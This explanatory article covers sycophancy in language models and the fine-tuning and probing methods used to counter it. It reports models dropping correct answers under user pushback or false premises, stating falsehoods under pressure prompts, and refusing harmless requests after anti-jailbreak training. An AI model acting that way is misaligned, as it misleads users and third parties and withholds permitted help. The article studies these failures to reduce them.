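# Fine-tuning and probing as ways to keep language models truthful under misleading prompts

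## What goes wrong under a misleading prompt, and what are the two remedies?

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer the same question differently depending on how someone asks it. For example, a model might answer "Canberra" when one user asks for the capital of Australia, but "Sydney" when another user asks the same question and adds "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney". The second user's input is a misleading prompt, meaning one with a cue that favours a false answer. The first user's question, which lacks the cue, is the neutral prompt.

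Developers have two broad remedies. They can fine-tune the model, training it further until the misleading cue no longer changes its answer. Or they can leave the model unchanged and use a probe, a small classifier that identifies from the model's internal computations which answer the model represents as true. Both remedies depend on the model having learned the correct answer, Canberra, so the reason for the wrong answer matters a good deal.

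The Canberra case is invented, but Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) found the same reversal on claims that are even easier to judge in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They asked Google's Flan-PaLM models whether they agreed with 2,500 false sums, such as "1 + 1 = 956446". With no opinion in the prompt, every model except the smallest rejected the sums close to 100% of the time. When the prompt introduced a user who agreed with the sum (a mathematics professor, in the paper's example), models of every size tended to agree too. Flan-PaLM is an old model family, and Wei and colleagues saw little of the effect in preliminary tests of ChatGPT and Bard. The experiment shows that a model can abandon an answer it otherwise gets right, but it doesn't measure how often current assistants do so.

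### Four kinds of misleading prompt

The cue can take several forms. In terms of the Canberra example:

- Stated false belief: "What is the capital of Australia? I'm fairly sure it's Sydney."
- Pushback after a correct answer: the model has answered Canberra, and the user replies "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"
- False premise: "Why did Australia choose Sydney as its capital?"
- An instruction or role that rewards a falsehood: "You sell tours of Sydney. Convince this customer that it is the national capital."

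A model is sycophantic when it gives way to a mistaken belief, pushback or a false premise, fitting its answer to what the user believes or wants to hear rather than to what is accurate. (OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it was sycophantic and flattered users.) *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on all three kinds of prompt. Even a tentative suggestion of a wrong answer, followed by "but I'm really not sure", reduced accuracy by up to 27%, with Llama 2 affected most and GPT-4 least. Under pushback, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions, though the researchers counted these admissions separately from changed answers.

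To test false premises, they took 15 famous poems, checked that each assistant could name the poet, and then asked for an analysis while crediting the poem to somebody else. The assistants often accepted the false attribution, for example by treating John Donne's "Song" as a work by Sylvia Plath. False premises pose a problem that the other cues don't, because to be truthful the model has to correct a claim the user didn't ask about.

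The tour seller prompt is a different kind of misleading prompt. The user may know that Canberra is the capital, and the person deceived is often a third party. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,500 examples of this kind. Each pairs a "pressure prompt", which gives the model a reason to state a falsehood, with neutral questions about the same fact. Among ten of the models tested, the share of examples on which a model contradicted its neutral answer ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Newer models have since replaced all ten.

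A model is sometimes right to change its answer in response to a prompt, because what a user says can be evidence. Ren and colleagues therefore excluded prompts claiming that "new evidence suggests" something, since a model might reasonably revise its view after reading them. How much a user's statement should count depends on the question. "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney" is almost no evidence against a fact found in every atlas, but the same words would be strong evidence on a question about the user's own workplace.

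### Ignorance, being misled, and how to count them

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia. It is misled if it answers Canberra under a neutral prompt but Sydney under a misleading one, and ignorant if it answers Sydney under both. Only the misled model can be corrected without new facts. Fine-tuning can train it to give its neutral-prompt answer under the misleading prompt too, and a probe can look for that answer inside the model. Training the ignorant model to disregard the user doesn't help, because it answers Sydney even when the user doesn't mislead it. It has to get the correct answer from more training data or a search tool.

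Wei and colleagues reasoned that if a model cannot determine whether a claim is true, it also cannot determine when to agree with the user and when to disagree, so training on such claims would teach it to answer at random. They therefore tested the model on each claim without the user's opinion and discarded the claims it got wrong.

The standard measure follows the same logic. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, define the sycophancy rate as

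sycophancy rate = (answers that start correct and turn wrong) ÷ (answers that start correct)

In one experiment, Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, answered questions from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions built around common misconceptions. After each answer, the model received a reply expressing doubt.

| First answer | Answer after pushback | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 31% |
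| Right | Wrong | 21% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 36% |
| Wrong | Right | 11% |

Out of every 100 questions, the model first answered 52 correctly and then got 21 of those wrong, so the rate is 21 ÷ 52, or about 40%. Dividing by all 100 would give 21% and make the model look steadier than it is, because the total includes 48 questions it had not answered correctly to begin with.

The measure has two weaknesses that affect everything built on it. First, a correct answer can be a lucky guess. A model that guesses at random on two-choice questions will "lose" half of its correct answers when asked again, even without pressure from the user. Ren and colleagues therefore asked the neutral question three times and set aside cases where the answers disagreed. Second, the measure doesn't count wrong answers that the user corrects. In the table's last row, pushback corrected the model on 11 questions in 100.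 A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score of zero but stay wrong on all 11. Rejecting what the user says even when the user is right is called over-correction, and a test can detect it only if the user is right in some of the prompts.

### Truthfulness and honesty

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes truthfulness from honesty. An AI system is truthful if what it says is true, and honest if what it says matches what it believes. The ignorant model that answers "Sydney" is untruthful but honest. The misled model is untruthful, and it is also dishonest if it still represents Canberra as the capital while it writes "Sydney".

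It is hard to establish what a model believes. Evans and colleagues preferred truthfulness as a public standard partly because checking it requires only the facts, not a theory of what it means for a machine to believe something. They also worried that rewarding honesty would favour systems that come to believe convenient falsehoods and then report them sincerely. Ren and colleagues take a practical approach and define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing presses it to answer otherwise. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda for the field, is more cautious and treats honesty as operationally undefined wherever researchers cannot tell what the model assesses as true. Honesty here means a match between what the model says and what it represents as true, as far as anyone can establish the latter. Researchers can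 try to establish it by asking the model neutrally or by reading its internals, but the two methods may give different results.

The distinction matters in practice because more knowledgeable models are not necessarily more honest. Across 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). On those figures, from early 2025, waiting for more knowledgeable models would not have solved the problem.

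### Why training on human approval can reward agreement

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with a mistaken user over one that corrects the user, agreement earns reward and the assistant learns to agree more often.

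The suspicion goes back to 2022, when, according to Wei and colleagues, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic found that larger models repeated users' views more often, and that RLHF did not reduce this tendency and sometimes increased it. Sharma and colleagues later used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data on 23 features, then fitted a statistical model to see which features predicted the raters' choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, but raters also favored truthful answers, and no single feature changed the probability that an answer was chosen by more than about six percentage points.

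Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when so modest a tilt grows. In their idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by a weight that rises exponentially with its reward, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Let *p* be the probability of agreeing with the user before training, *m₁* the average weight of agreeing answers, *m₀* that of correcting answers and *Z* the average over all answers. Training then changes the probability of agreement by

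*p*(1 − *p*)(*m₁* − *m₀*) ÷ *Z*

Suppose the model answers Sydney 20% of the time under the misleading prompt (*p* = 0.2), and agreeing answers carry twice the weight of correcting ones (*m₁* = 2, *m₀* = 1, so *Z* = 1.2). Training then raises the rate of Sydney answers by 0.2 × 0.8 × 1 ÷ 1.2, or about 13 percentage points, to one third. If correcting answers carried the greater weight, the same training would lower the rate. If the model almost never answered Sydney before training, *p*(1 − *p*) would be close to zero and the rate would barely change.

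Shapira and colleagues used publicly available reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of a set of prompts containing a user's mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, but the correcting answers scored higher on the majority.

Newer evidence also suggests that human feedback is only one of several causes of sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three sets of human ratings and found that raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one. The gap, as a share of all comparisons, was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Ties were the most common result in all three, and the gap was often largest where the user's claim was valid and agreement was the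 right response. They also found a cause unrelated to raters: across 14 models, putting a matching profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven points. Sharma and colleagues had already seen sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began. Collecting more human feedback in the usual way is therefore not a dependable cure.

### What each remedy touches

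A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer updates every token's list using information from the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's list to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats the process. The list that a layer computes for a token is called an activation, and the numbers that determine how the layers compute are called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one user to the next, while the activations are computed anew for every prompt. The words "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney" therefore change the answer by changing the activations, not the weights.

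Fine-tuning is further training that changes a model's weights. A developer collects prompts paired with the answers the model should give, then repeatedly measures how far the model's outputs are from those answers and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference, many thousands of times. Changing all the weights in a large model takes a lot of memory, so many teams use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices whose product is added to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 block of nearly 17 million weights, a typical LoRA setting trains about 65,000 numbers.

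A probe doesn't change the model's weights. To build one, researchers run the model on statements they know to be true or false, record the activations at some layer, and train a classifier to tell the two apart. The classifier is usually linear. It multiplies each number in the activation *h* by a learned coefficient, adds up the results, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1 (σ(*w*·*h* + *b*)). What a probe detects depends on the labels it is trained on. Genadi and colleagues used the same formula with different labels, so their probes separate sycophantic replies from steadfast ones rather than true statements from false ones.

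Researchers usually evaluate a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that it scores a random true statement above a random false one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. If three true statements score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two false ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the true statement scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. AUROC measures only how well the probe ranks statements. Classifying them also requires a cut-off below which a statement counts as false, and a probe with a high AUROC can still classify badly if the cut-off is poorly chosen.

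Fine-tuning, when it works, changes the model's output, so a user who is fairly sure that Australia's capital is Sydney reads "Canberra". A probe estimates from the model's activations what it represents as true. This assumes that the activations still encode the true answer when the model writes a false one. A probe alone doesn't change the output, so the user still sees "Sydney" unless its low truth score prompts a person, a program or an intervention on the activations to correct it.

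## How is a model fine-tuned to resist misleading prompts?

To make a model resist misleading prompts, a developer fine-tunes it on prompts that contain a misleading cue, each paired with the correct answer. In the Canberra example, the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia? I'm fairly sure it's Sydney" and the target is "Canberra". The usual measure of how far the model is from the target is the cross-entropy loss:

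loss = −Σ log *p*(next token of the target, given the prompt and the target so far)

The sum runs over the tokens of the target, and *p* is the probability the model gives to each one. If "Canberra" is a single token with a probability of 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.1.

The loss doesn't depend on why the model produces the target. A model could lower it on this example by learning to disregard the user's opinion, to always contradict the user, or to answer "Canberra" more often. Only the first would help both when a user is wrong about something else and when a user is right, so much depends on which examples the developer chooses.

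### Synthetic claims with random opinions

Wei and colleagues built their examples from 17 public datasets for classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or whether two sentences mean the same thing. Each dataset pairs a text with its correct label, so a program can turn the pair into a true claim ("this movie is great" is positive sentiment) or a false one ("this movie is great" is not positive sentiment). The program adds an invented user, a professor of linguistics with a random name, age and university, who agrees or disagrees with the claim at random. The model must choose "Agree" or "Disagree", and the correct choice depends only on whether the claim is true.

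If the datasets had covered capital cities, Canberra would have produced four kinds of example:

| Claim | User's opinion | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | Agrees | Agree |
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | Disagrees | Agree |
| Canberra is not the capital of Australia | Agrees | Disagree |
| Canberra is not the capital of Australia | Disagrees | Disagree |

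A model that judges each claim on its merits gets all four rows right. Always agreeing with the user gets only the first and last rows right, and always disagreeing gets only the middle two.

This training assumes that the model can tell whether a claim is true, so Wei and colleagues discarded the claims each model got wrong when no user gave an opinion. For example, a model that answered "Sydney" when asked neutrally for Australia's capital would not train on the examples about Canberra. Flan-PaLM-62B, a model with 62 billion weights, rejected false sums almost perfectly after training on filtered examples, but behaved erratically after training on unfiltered ones.

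Wei and colleagues trained the models for 1,000 steps on a mix of five parts new examples to one part general instruction-following data, which was included so that the models would keep their other skills. This took about 20 minutes on 64 of Google's chips for the smallest model and six hours on 512 chips for the largest. With longer training, sycophancy on questions of opinion slowly began to rise again.

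The tuned models matched the user's view 4.7% to 10.0% less often than before on questions about politics, philosophy and language research that have no correct answer. On the false sums, all but the smallest model reached nearly perfect accuracy even when the user endorsed the sum, although the training examples contained no mathematics. Scores on two general benchmarks changed by −1.6 to +0.6 percentage points, no more than they did when ordinary instruction training continued for the same number of steps.

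The smallest model, Flan-PaLM-8B, got worse and agreed with every false sum. Wei and colleagues suggest that it was too small to tell true claims from false ones, so the filter kept examples it had answered correctly by chance. Another possible explanation is that every false claim in the examples contained the word "not" and no true claim did, so a model could learn to disagree whenever it read "not" and to agree otherwise. A model following that rule would agree with "1 + 1 = 956446". The larger models evidently learned something better, but a template can easily offer a shortcut that its designers didn't intend.

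The evidence from the sums is also limited because all of them were false, so a model that had learned to reject every sum would have scored 100%. Wei and colleagues considered adding true sums, but in preliminary tests the models couldn't reliably recognise those even when the prompt contained no user opinion.

Some newer methods use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its answers instead of giving it a text to copy. Researchers can make a probe's score part of the reward. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applies the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring rule that favours answers more common than respondents predicted, to a small model called SmolLM. In one example, a user claims that prenatal vitamins cause birth defects and then asks whether pregnant people should take them. Before training, the model reasoned that the claim was false but still gave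 the answer the claim implied. Training fixed that case, but the paper also includes three others in which training changed nothing or made the answer worse.

### Using the model's own neutral answer

Wei and colleagues needed a correct label for every claim, but consistency training uses the model's own answers as targets instead. For example, if the model answers "Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital, it can be trained to give the same answer when the prompt also mentions Sydney.

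Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two versions of the idea at Google DeepMind. The first works on the model's output, and James Chua and colleagues had introduced it earlier under the name bias-augmented consistency training. It has three steps:

1. Ask the model the neutral question, "What is the capital of Australia?", and save its reply.
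2. Add a cue to the question, such as "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney".
3. Train the model to give the saved reply to the new prompt.

If *y* is the saved reply, the loss is the same cross-entropy as before:

output loss = −Σ log *p*(next token of *y*, given the misleading prompt and *y* so far)

The second version, activation consistency training, works on the model's internal computations while it reads the prompt. It compares the activations under the misleading prompt with those that the original model computed under the neutral prompt, and trains the model to bring them together:

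activation loss = average of ‖*h*(misleading prompt) − *h₀*(neutral prompt)‖²

Here *h* is an activation of the model in training, and *h₀* is the matching activation of a fixed copy of the model from before training. The double bars mean the distance between the two lists of numbers, and the average is over all layers and the final tokens that the two prompts share. If an activation had only two numbers, (0.9, 0.2) under the neutral prompt and (0.5, 0.5) under the misleading one, the squared distance would be 0.4² + 0.3² = 0.25.

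Irpan and colleagues first checked whether matching activations would help. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on misleading prompts and overwrote its activations with those from the neutral prompts. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, compared with 49% normally. Overwriting a single layer raised this to only 65%, so they trained on all layers.

Because the loss covers only the final tokens that both prompts share, it covers more of the prompt when the cue comes early. If the user writes "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney. What is the capital of Australia?", the whole question follows the cue, so the loss covers all of it. If the opinion comes last, as in the original Canberra prompt, the two prompts share little more than the marker that ends them. Irpan and colleagues tried training on all positions, but training became unstable.

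The sycophancy experiments used multiple-choice questions from three datasets and added a user who preferred a wrong option. The models were then tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that spans dozens of subjects. The first three columns below give the percentage of questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, and the last three give its accuracy on MMLU without any suggestion.

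| Model | Avoided, untrained | Avoided, output version | Avoided, activation version | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, output version | Accuracy, activation version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 76.9 | 78.7 | 77.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 65.9 | 66.0 | 66.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 81.4 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
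| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 |

On the four Gemma models, both the output version and the activation version improved resistance by roughly 10 to 15 points, and accuracy mostly held or rose slightly. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest model, improved less. The output version raised its resistance by about three points. The activation version raised it by less than one point, which is within the margin of error, and accuracy fell by 2.5 points. Gemini was already fairly resistant, so it had less room to improve, and Irpan and colleagues ran it with its step-by-step reasoning turned off.

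The percentages also aren't sycophancy rates as Genadi and colleagues define them, because they include questions the model couldn't answer in the first place.

The two versions perform similarly on the Gemma models but seem to work differently. In Gemma 3 4B, training on outputs pushed the activations for the two prompts further apart, even though the answers became more consistent. A model can therefore learn to answer "Canberra" under both prompts while still processing them differently.

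#### Why the targets should be fresh

A developer could save effort by reusing answers that an older model wrote. To test the drawbacks, Irpan and colleagues trained the same models on replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on MMLU fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, and it avoided the user's wrong suggestion less often (81.4%, down from 86.0%).

This can happen because the cross-entropy loss rewards the model for reproducing everything in the target, including the older model's mistakes and way of reasoning. Under the neutral prompt, the model already assigns a high probability to a reply it has just written itself, so it mostly has to learn to give the same reply when the cue is present. Fresh targets also keep the training in line with the developer's current rules for how the model should respond, which may have changed since the old targets were written.

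The damage from stale targets depends on where they come from. The GPT-3.5 replies did almost no harm to Gemma 2 27B, which was much weaker than Gemini. Irpan and colleagues also trained models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to extract harmful answers. In that training, stale targets from models only one generation old did not do consistently worse than fresh ones.

#### What consistency can spoil

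Training had a clearer side effect in the jailbreak experiments. Output training cut the success rate of one set of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also answered fewer harmless requests. On a set of 105 requests that only looked harmful, the share it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. The activation version kept that share at 95.2% but stopped far fewer attacks. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would reduce this side effect.

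Direct preference optimisation can also make a model less resistant to misleading prompts. It uses the same pairs of prompts but trains the model to prefer its neutral reply over its misled one. It gave Gemma 2 2B the highest resistance of any method (72.0%) but lowered Gemini's from 86.0% to 73.0%.

A more basic limitation is that consistency training depends on the model's neutral answer being good. If a model wrongly answers "Sydney" to the neutral question, the training teaches it to give that answer more reliably. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that the method can make bad behaviour consistent as well as good behaviour, and *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) is about this risk. Removing the bad cases requires a person or a set of correct answers to identify them, so the method then saves less labelling.

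### Training only the parts responsible

Both methods described so far train a large part of the model, although Irpan and colleagues left some components unchanged to save memory. If only a few components cause the sycophancy, a developer might train only those. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) call this pinpoint tuning in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*. They looked for the responsible components among the attention heads, the units within each layer that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones.

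To find them, they used a technique called path patching. Suppose the model has answered "Canberra" and the user replies "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The researchers run the model on this conversation, and then on a copy in which the user says "I do think that's right" instead. They go back to the first conversation and replace the output of one head with its output from the second, while holding the other heads fixed. If the model becomes less inclined to begin its reply with "Apologies" and more inclined to begin with "Yes, I'm sure", that head contributes to the sycophancy. The measure is

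*F* = score for apologising ÷ (score for apologising + score for standing firm)

and a head's importance is the percentage by which the replacement changes *F*. In Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta, two of the most influential heads lowered it by 5.1% and 3.8%. About 4% of heads had a noticeable effect, and when Chen and colleagues disabled heads one by one, starting with the most influential, the rate of apologies fell from 100% to 18%.

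They then trained only the top 64 heads, using two kinds of conversation in which the user doubts the model's first answer. If that answer is right, the target reply explains it and stands by it, and if it is wrong, the target reply corrects it and apologises. For example, the model should keep its answer if it first said Canberra but change it if it first said Sydney, even though the user says the same thing in both cases.

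The share of correct answers that Llama-2-13B kept under pushback rose from 19% to 84% with full fine-tuning and to 87% with pinpoint tuning. Full fine-tuning looks less successful when judged by how many answers were right before and after the pushback, which Chen and colleagues also report. The table shows what those figures imply for every 100 questions, with the number of corrected answers worked out by subtraction.

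| Llama-2-13B | Right at first | Still right after pushback | Wrong at first, then corrected | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49 | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| Full fine-tuning | 34 | 29 | 3 | 32 |
| Pinpoint tuning | 47 | 41 | 7 | 48 |

After full fine-tuning, the model kept its correct answers but gave fewer of them to begin with, so it ended up with only two more correct answers per 100 questions than before tuning. Pinpoint tuning avoided most of that loss and ended with 18 more. Full fine-tuning also harmed other skills. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it lowered Llama-2-13B's accuracy from 33.9% to 25.3%, while pinpoint tuning left it at 35.5%. On a test of everyday reasoning, full fine-tuning lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 65.8% to 8.2%.

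It is less clear that choosing the right heads prevents the damage. When Chen and colleagues trained 64 randomly chosen heads, the model kept 74% of its correct answers and was right on about 46% of questions after pushback, close to the 48% for the selected heads. A model trained with LoRA throughout kept 80% of its correct answers and scored higher on GSM8K than the pinpoint-tuned model. Limiting how much training can change the model seems to provide most of the protection, and choosing the heads carefully also makes the model more resistant to pushback.

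Results also varied by model family. Full fine-tuning did little damage to Alibaba's Qwen models, and in the largest one, pinpoint tuning kept only half a percentage point more of the correct answers than full fine-tuning. Without any training, adding a few examples of good behaviour to the prompt raised the share of correct answers Qwen-14B kept from 43% to 77%, but the same examples had no effect on Llama-2-13B.

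Applying training to only some of a model's layers can make it less effective. When Irpan and colleagues applied activation training to only the second half of Gemma 2 2B's layers, the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion 60% of the time, compared with 64% when they applied it to all layers. This suggests that including the earlier layers helps.

### Teaching a model to reject a false premise

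A question such as "Why did Australia choose Sydney as its capital?" calls for a different kind of answer because it rests on a mistake, which the model has to recognise and explain. The user hasn't offered an opinion for the model to ignore, and the question has no neutral version whose answer the developer could copy.

Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Won't Get Fooled Again*, found that models often had the knowledge to do this but didn't use it. GPT-3, for example, told them that tiger eggs are larger than chicken eggs. When they asked whether tigers lay eggs, it correctly said no. They therefore asked 20 people to write 2,365 questions with false premises, together with explanations of what was wrong. The writers also changed each question as little as possible to make its premise true. The Canberra example would produce this pair:

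- "Why did Australia choose Sydney as its capital?" The target labels this a "tricky question" and explains that the capital is Canberra.
- "Why did Australia choose Canberra as its capital?" The target labels this a "true question" and answers it.

Because the two questions are so alike, a model can't learn to tell them apart from their style. It has to check the premise.

The model writes the label first, then the explanation or answer. The label is only a couple of tokens long, so a mistake in it would add little to the ordinary loss. Hu and colleagues therefore added a second loss that covers only the label and gave it equal weight. With 256 pairs of questions, this raised label accuracy from 76.2% to 79.2% in MACAW-11B, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters. With all 1,187 training pairs, accuracy reached 87.1%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

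Training MACAW-11B to spot false premises also made it reject valid questions. It wrongly rejected 12.6% of questions from an ordinary science test after training on all the pairs, and 23.9% after training on 256 pairs. Hu and colleagues reduced this by mixing some ordinary questions back into the training, a technique called data replay. With the full training set, replay cut wrong rejections to 1.4%, and the model still spotted false premises almost as well as without replay (86.7%). The quality of its ordinary answers recovered only partly. Its score for overlap with the reference answers was 55 before training, 32 after training without replay and 49 after training with replay.

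The questions in this dataset are easy for people, and Hu and colleagues noted that ChatGPT could already handle them. Their results are more useful for learning how to construct such training than for judging how current models perform.

### Over-correction

A model can over-correct by rejecting an ordinary question as a trick. The over-correction that matters most for sycophancy is when the model rejects a correct suggestion from the user, for example by sticking with "Sydney" as Australia's capital after the user suggests Canberra.

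Researchers can detect the problem by measuring changes in both directions. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) does this by splitting questions according to the model's first answer. If the answer was right, the user pushes back without giving any new information, and the test measures the sycophancy rate. If the answer was wrong, the user supplies relevant evidence, and the test measures how often the model corrects itself:

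rational updating = (wrong answers corrected) ÷ (answers wrong at first)

A good model has a low sycophancy rate and a high rate of rational updating.

*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested models on 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly, adding the correct answer as a tentative suggestion that ended with "I am not sure". Models that had undergone supervised fine-tuning against sycophancy accepted the correct suggestion only 27.4% to 46.7% of the time. With the paper's own method, which uses reinforcement learning to reward good reasoning, a Mistral model accepted it 64.8% of the time and a Qwen model 79.6%.

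A perfect score on that test wouldn't be desirable by itself. A tentative suggestion looks the same whether it is right or wrong, so a model that accepted every one would also accept the wrong ones. The acceptance rate is informative only alongside the sycophancy rate for the same kind of suggestion.

The fine-tuning methods differ in how well they guard against over-correction. Wei and colleagues give the invented users in their examples random opinions. This is a sensible safeguard because the user is right about half the time, so a habit of contradicting users would raise the loss. However, their test with false sums did not check whether the safeguard worked. Hu and colleagues use paired questions and data replay to prevent over-correction when training on false premises, and their model's low rate of wrong rejections shows that this was effective.

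Pinpoint tuning has a similar safeguard, the conversations where the model should admit a mistake, but it seems to have worked only partly. In the table above, before any tuning, Llama-2-13B corrected 21 of its 51 wrong answers after pushback (about 41%). It corrected 7 of 53 (about 13%) after pinpoint tuning and about 5% after full fine-tuning. Some of the original corrections were probably luck, since a model that changes nearly every answer will sometimes reach the right one. Even so, the trained models rarely corrected a mistake when the user questioned it.

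Consistency training offers the least protection against ignoring correct suggestions. It trains the model to give the answer it would have given without the user's opinion, so a perfectly consistent model that would name Sydney as Australia's capital won't change its answer when a user suggests Canberra. Irpan and colleagues didn't measure this effect because they used only wrong suggestions in their sycophancy training and tests, but they warn that models might learn to ignore too much.

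One-sided training data can also make a model agree too readily. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* describes a set of arithmetic problems in which the user always proposes the correct answer and the model confirms it. Models trained on these problems then confirm wrong answers too. The paper's test includes prompts where the user proposes a correct answer, a wrong answer or no answer, and a developer could use the same design to check any of the fine-tuning recipes.

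Even without fine-tuning, a model that resists wrong hints may also reject some valid ones. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 on 500 mathematics problems, each once with a wrong hint and once with a valid one. When the model used ordinary ways of checking its own work, it followed roughly 8% to 11% of the wrong hints and accepted all the valid ones. A stricter check on its reasoning eliminated the errors from wrong hints but also rejected 12% of the valid hints. These rejections didn't lower accuracy, because the model then solved the problem again for itself, so their main effect was to require more computation.

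Over-correction also depends on how much the model can write before it answers. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), a user's doubt can be useful feedback even without an explanation if the model has space to reason, because it prompts the model to recheck its answer. A fine-tuned model may therefore seem stubborn in a test that demands a one-word reply but correct itself more often when it can reason first.

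## How does a probe read the truth, and does it still do so when the prompt misleads?

Accurate probes are fairly easy to build on neutral prompts. They help against misleading prompts only if they still give a low score to a false claim such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia" once the model has started to agree with a user who believes it.

### Building a probe step by step

Fu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized but Deceptive?*, built their probes in five steps:

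1. They took true and false statements on six topics, such as cities, inventors and Spanish vocabulary ("The Spanish word 'dos' means 'enemy'" is a false one).
2. They put each statement in a prompt that asked the model to assess it as "True" or "False".
3. They recorded the activation at every layer for the last token before the answer. An activation carries no information from later tokens, so they needed a token that comes after the whole statement.
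4. For each layer, they fitted a linear classifier to separate the activations of true statements from those of false ones.
5. They fitted the classifier on five topics, tested it on the sixth, and repeated this until every topic had served as the test.

Testing the probe on a topic it wasn't trained on guards against memorisation. A probe trained on hundreds of statements about cities could do well on more of them by learning which place names tend to come with which label, but that wouldn't help it with Spanish vocabulary. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on the unseen topic rose steeply from the lower to the middle layers and levelled off near 100%.

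The score is σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), as before, with σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*)). Methods differ in how they choose the coefficients *w* and the constant *b*. Logistic regression searches for the values that minimise

loss = −Σ log(probability given to the correct label) + λ‖*w*‖²

where λ sets the strength of a penalty on large coefficients. The difference-of-means method needs no search. It takes the average activation of the true statements, *μ₁*, and of the false ones, *μ₀*, and places the boundary halfway between them:

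*w* = *μ₁* − *μ₀*

*b* = −*w*·(*μ₁* + *μ₀*) ÷ 2

Researchers call *w* a truth direction because the activations for true and false statements separate along it. The example below uses invented activations with two numbers each instead of about four thousand.

| Statement | Activation | *w*·*h* + *b* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia (true) | (3, 1) | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Paris is the capital of France (true) | (5, 3) | 3.5 | 0.97 |
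| Sydney is the capital of Australia (false) | (1, 2) | −3.5 | 0.03 |
| Lyon is the capital of France (false) | (3, 4) | −1.5 | 0.18 |

The true statements average (4, 2) and the false ones (2, 3), so *w* = (2, −1). The halfway point is (3, 2.5), which makes *b* = −3.5. Combining the two numbers in the activation separates all four statements, but neither number does so alone. The first is 3 for both Canberra and Lyon, and the second also overlaps between true and false statements. If "Ottawa is the capital of Canada", which the probe has not seen, has the activation (4, 2), its total is 8 − 2 − 3.5 = 2.5 and its score is 0.92.

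Logistic regression needs the penalty to keep the coefficients from growing without limit. With the coefficients above, the first part of the loss is 0.46. Doubling *w* and *b* reduces it to 0.10 without moving the boundary, and doubling them again reduces it further. Success on the fitting statements is weak evidence that a probe reads truth. With thousands of numbers per activation and only a few hundred statements, some direction will nearly always separate the true statements from the false ones, whether or not it has anything to do with truth.

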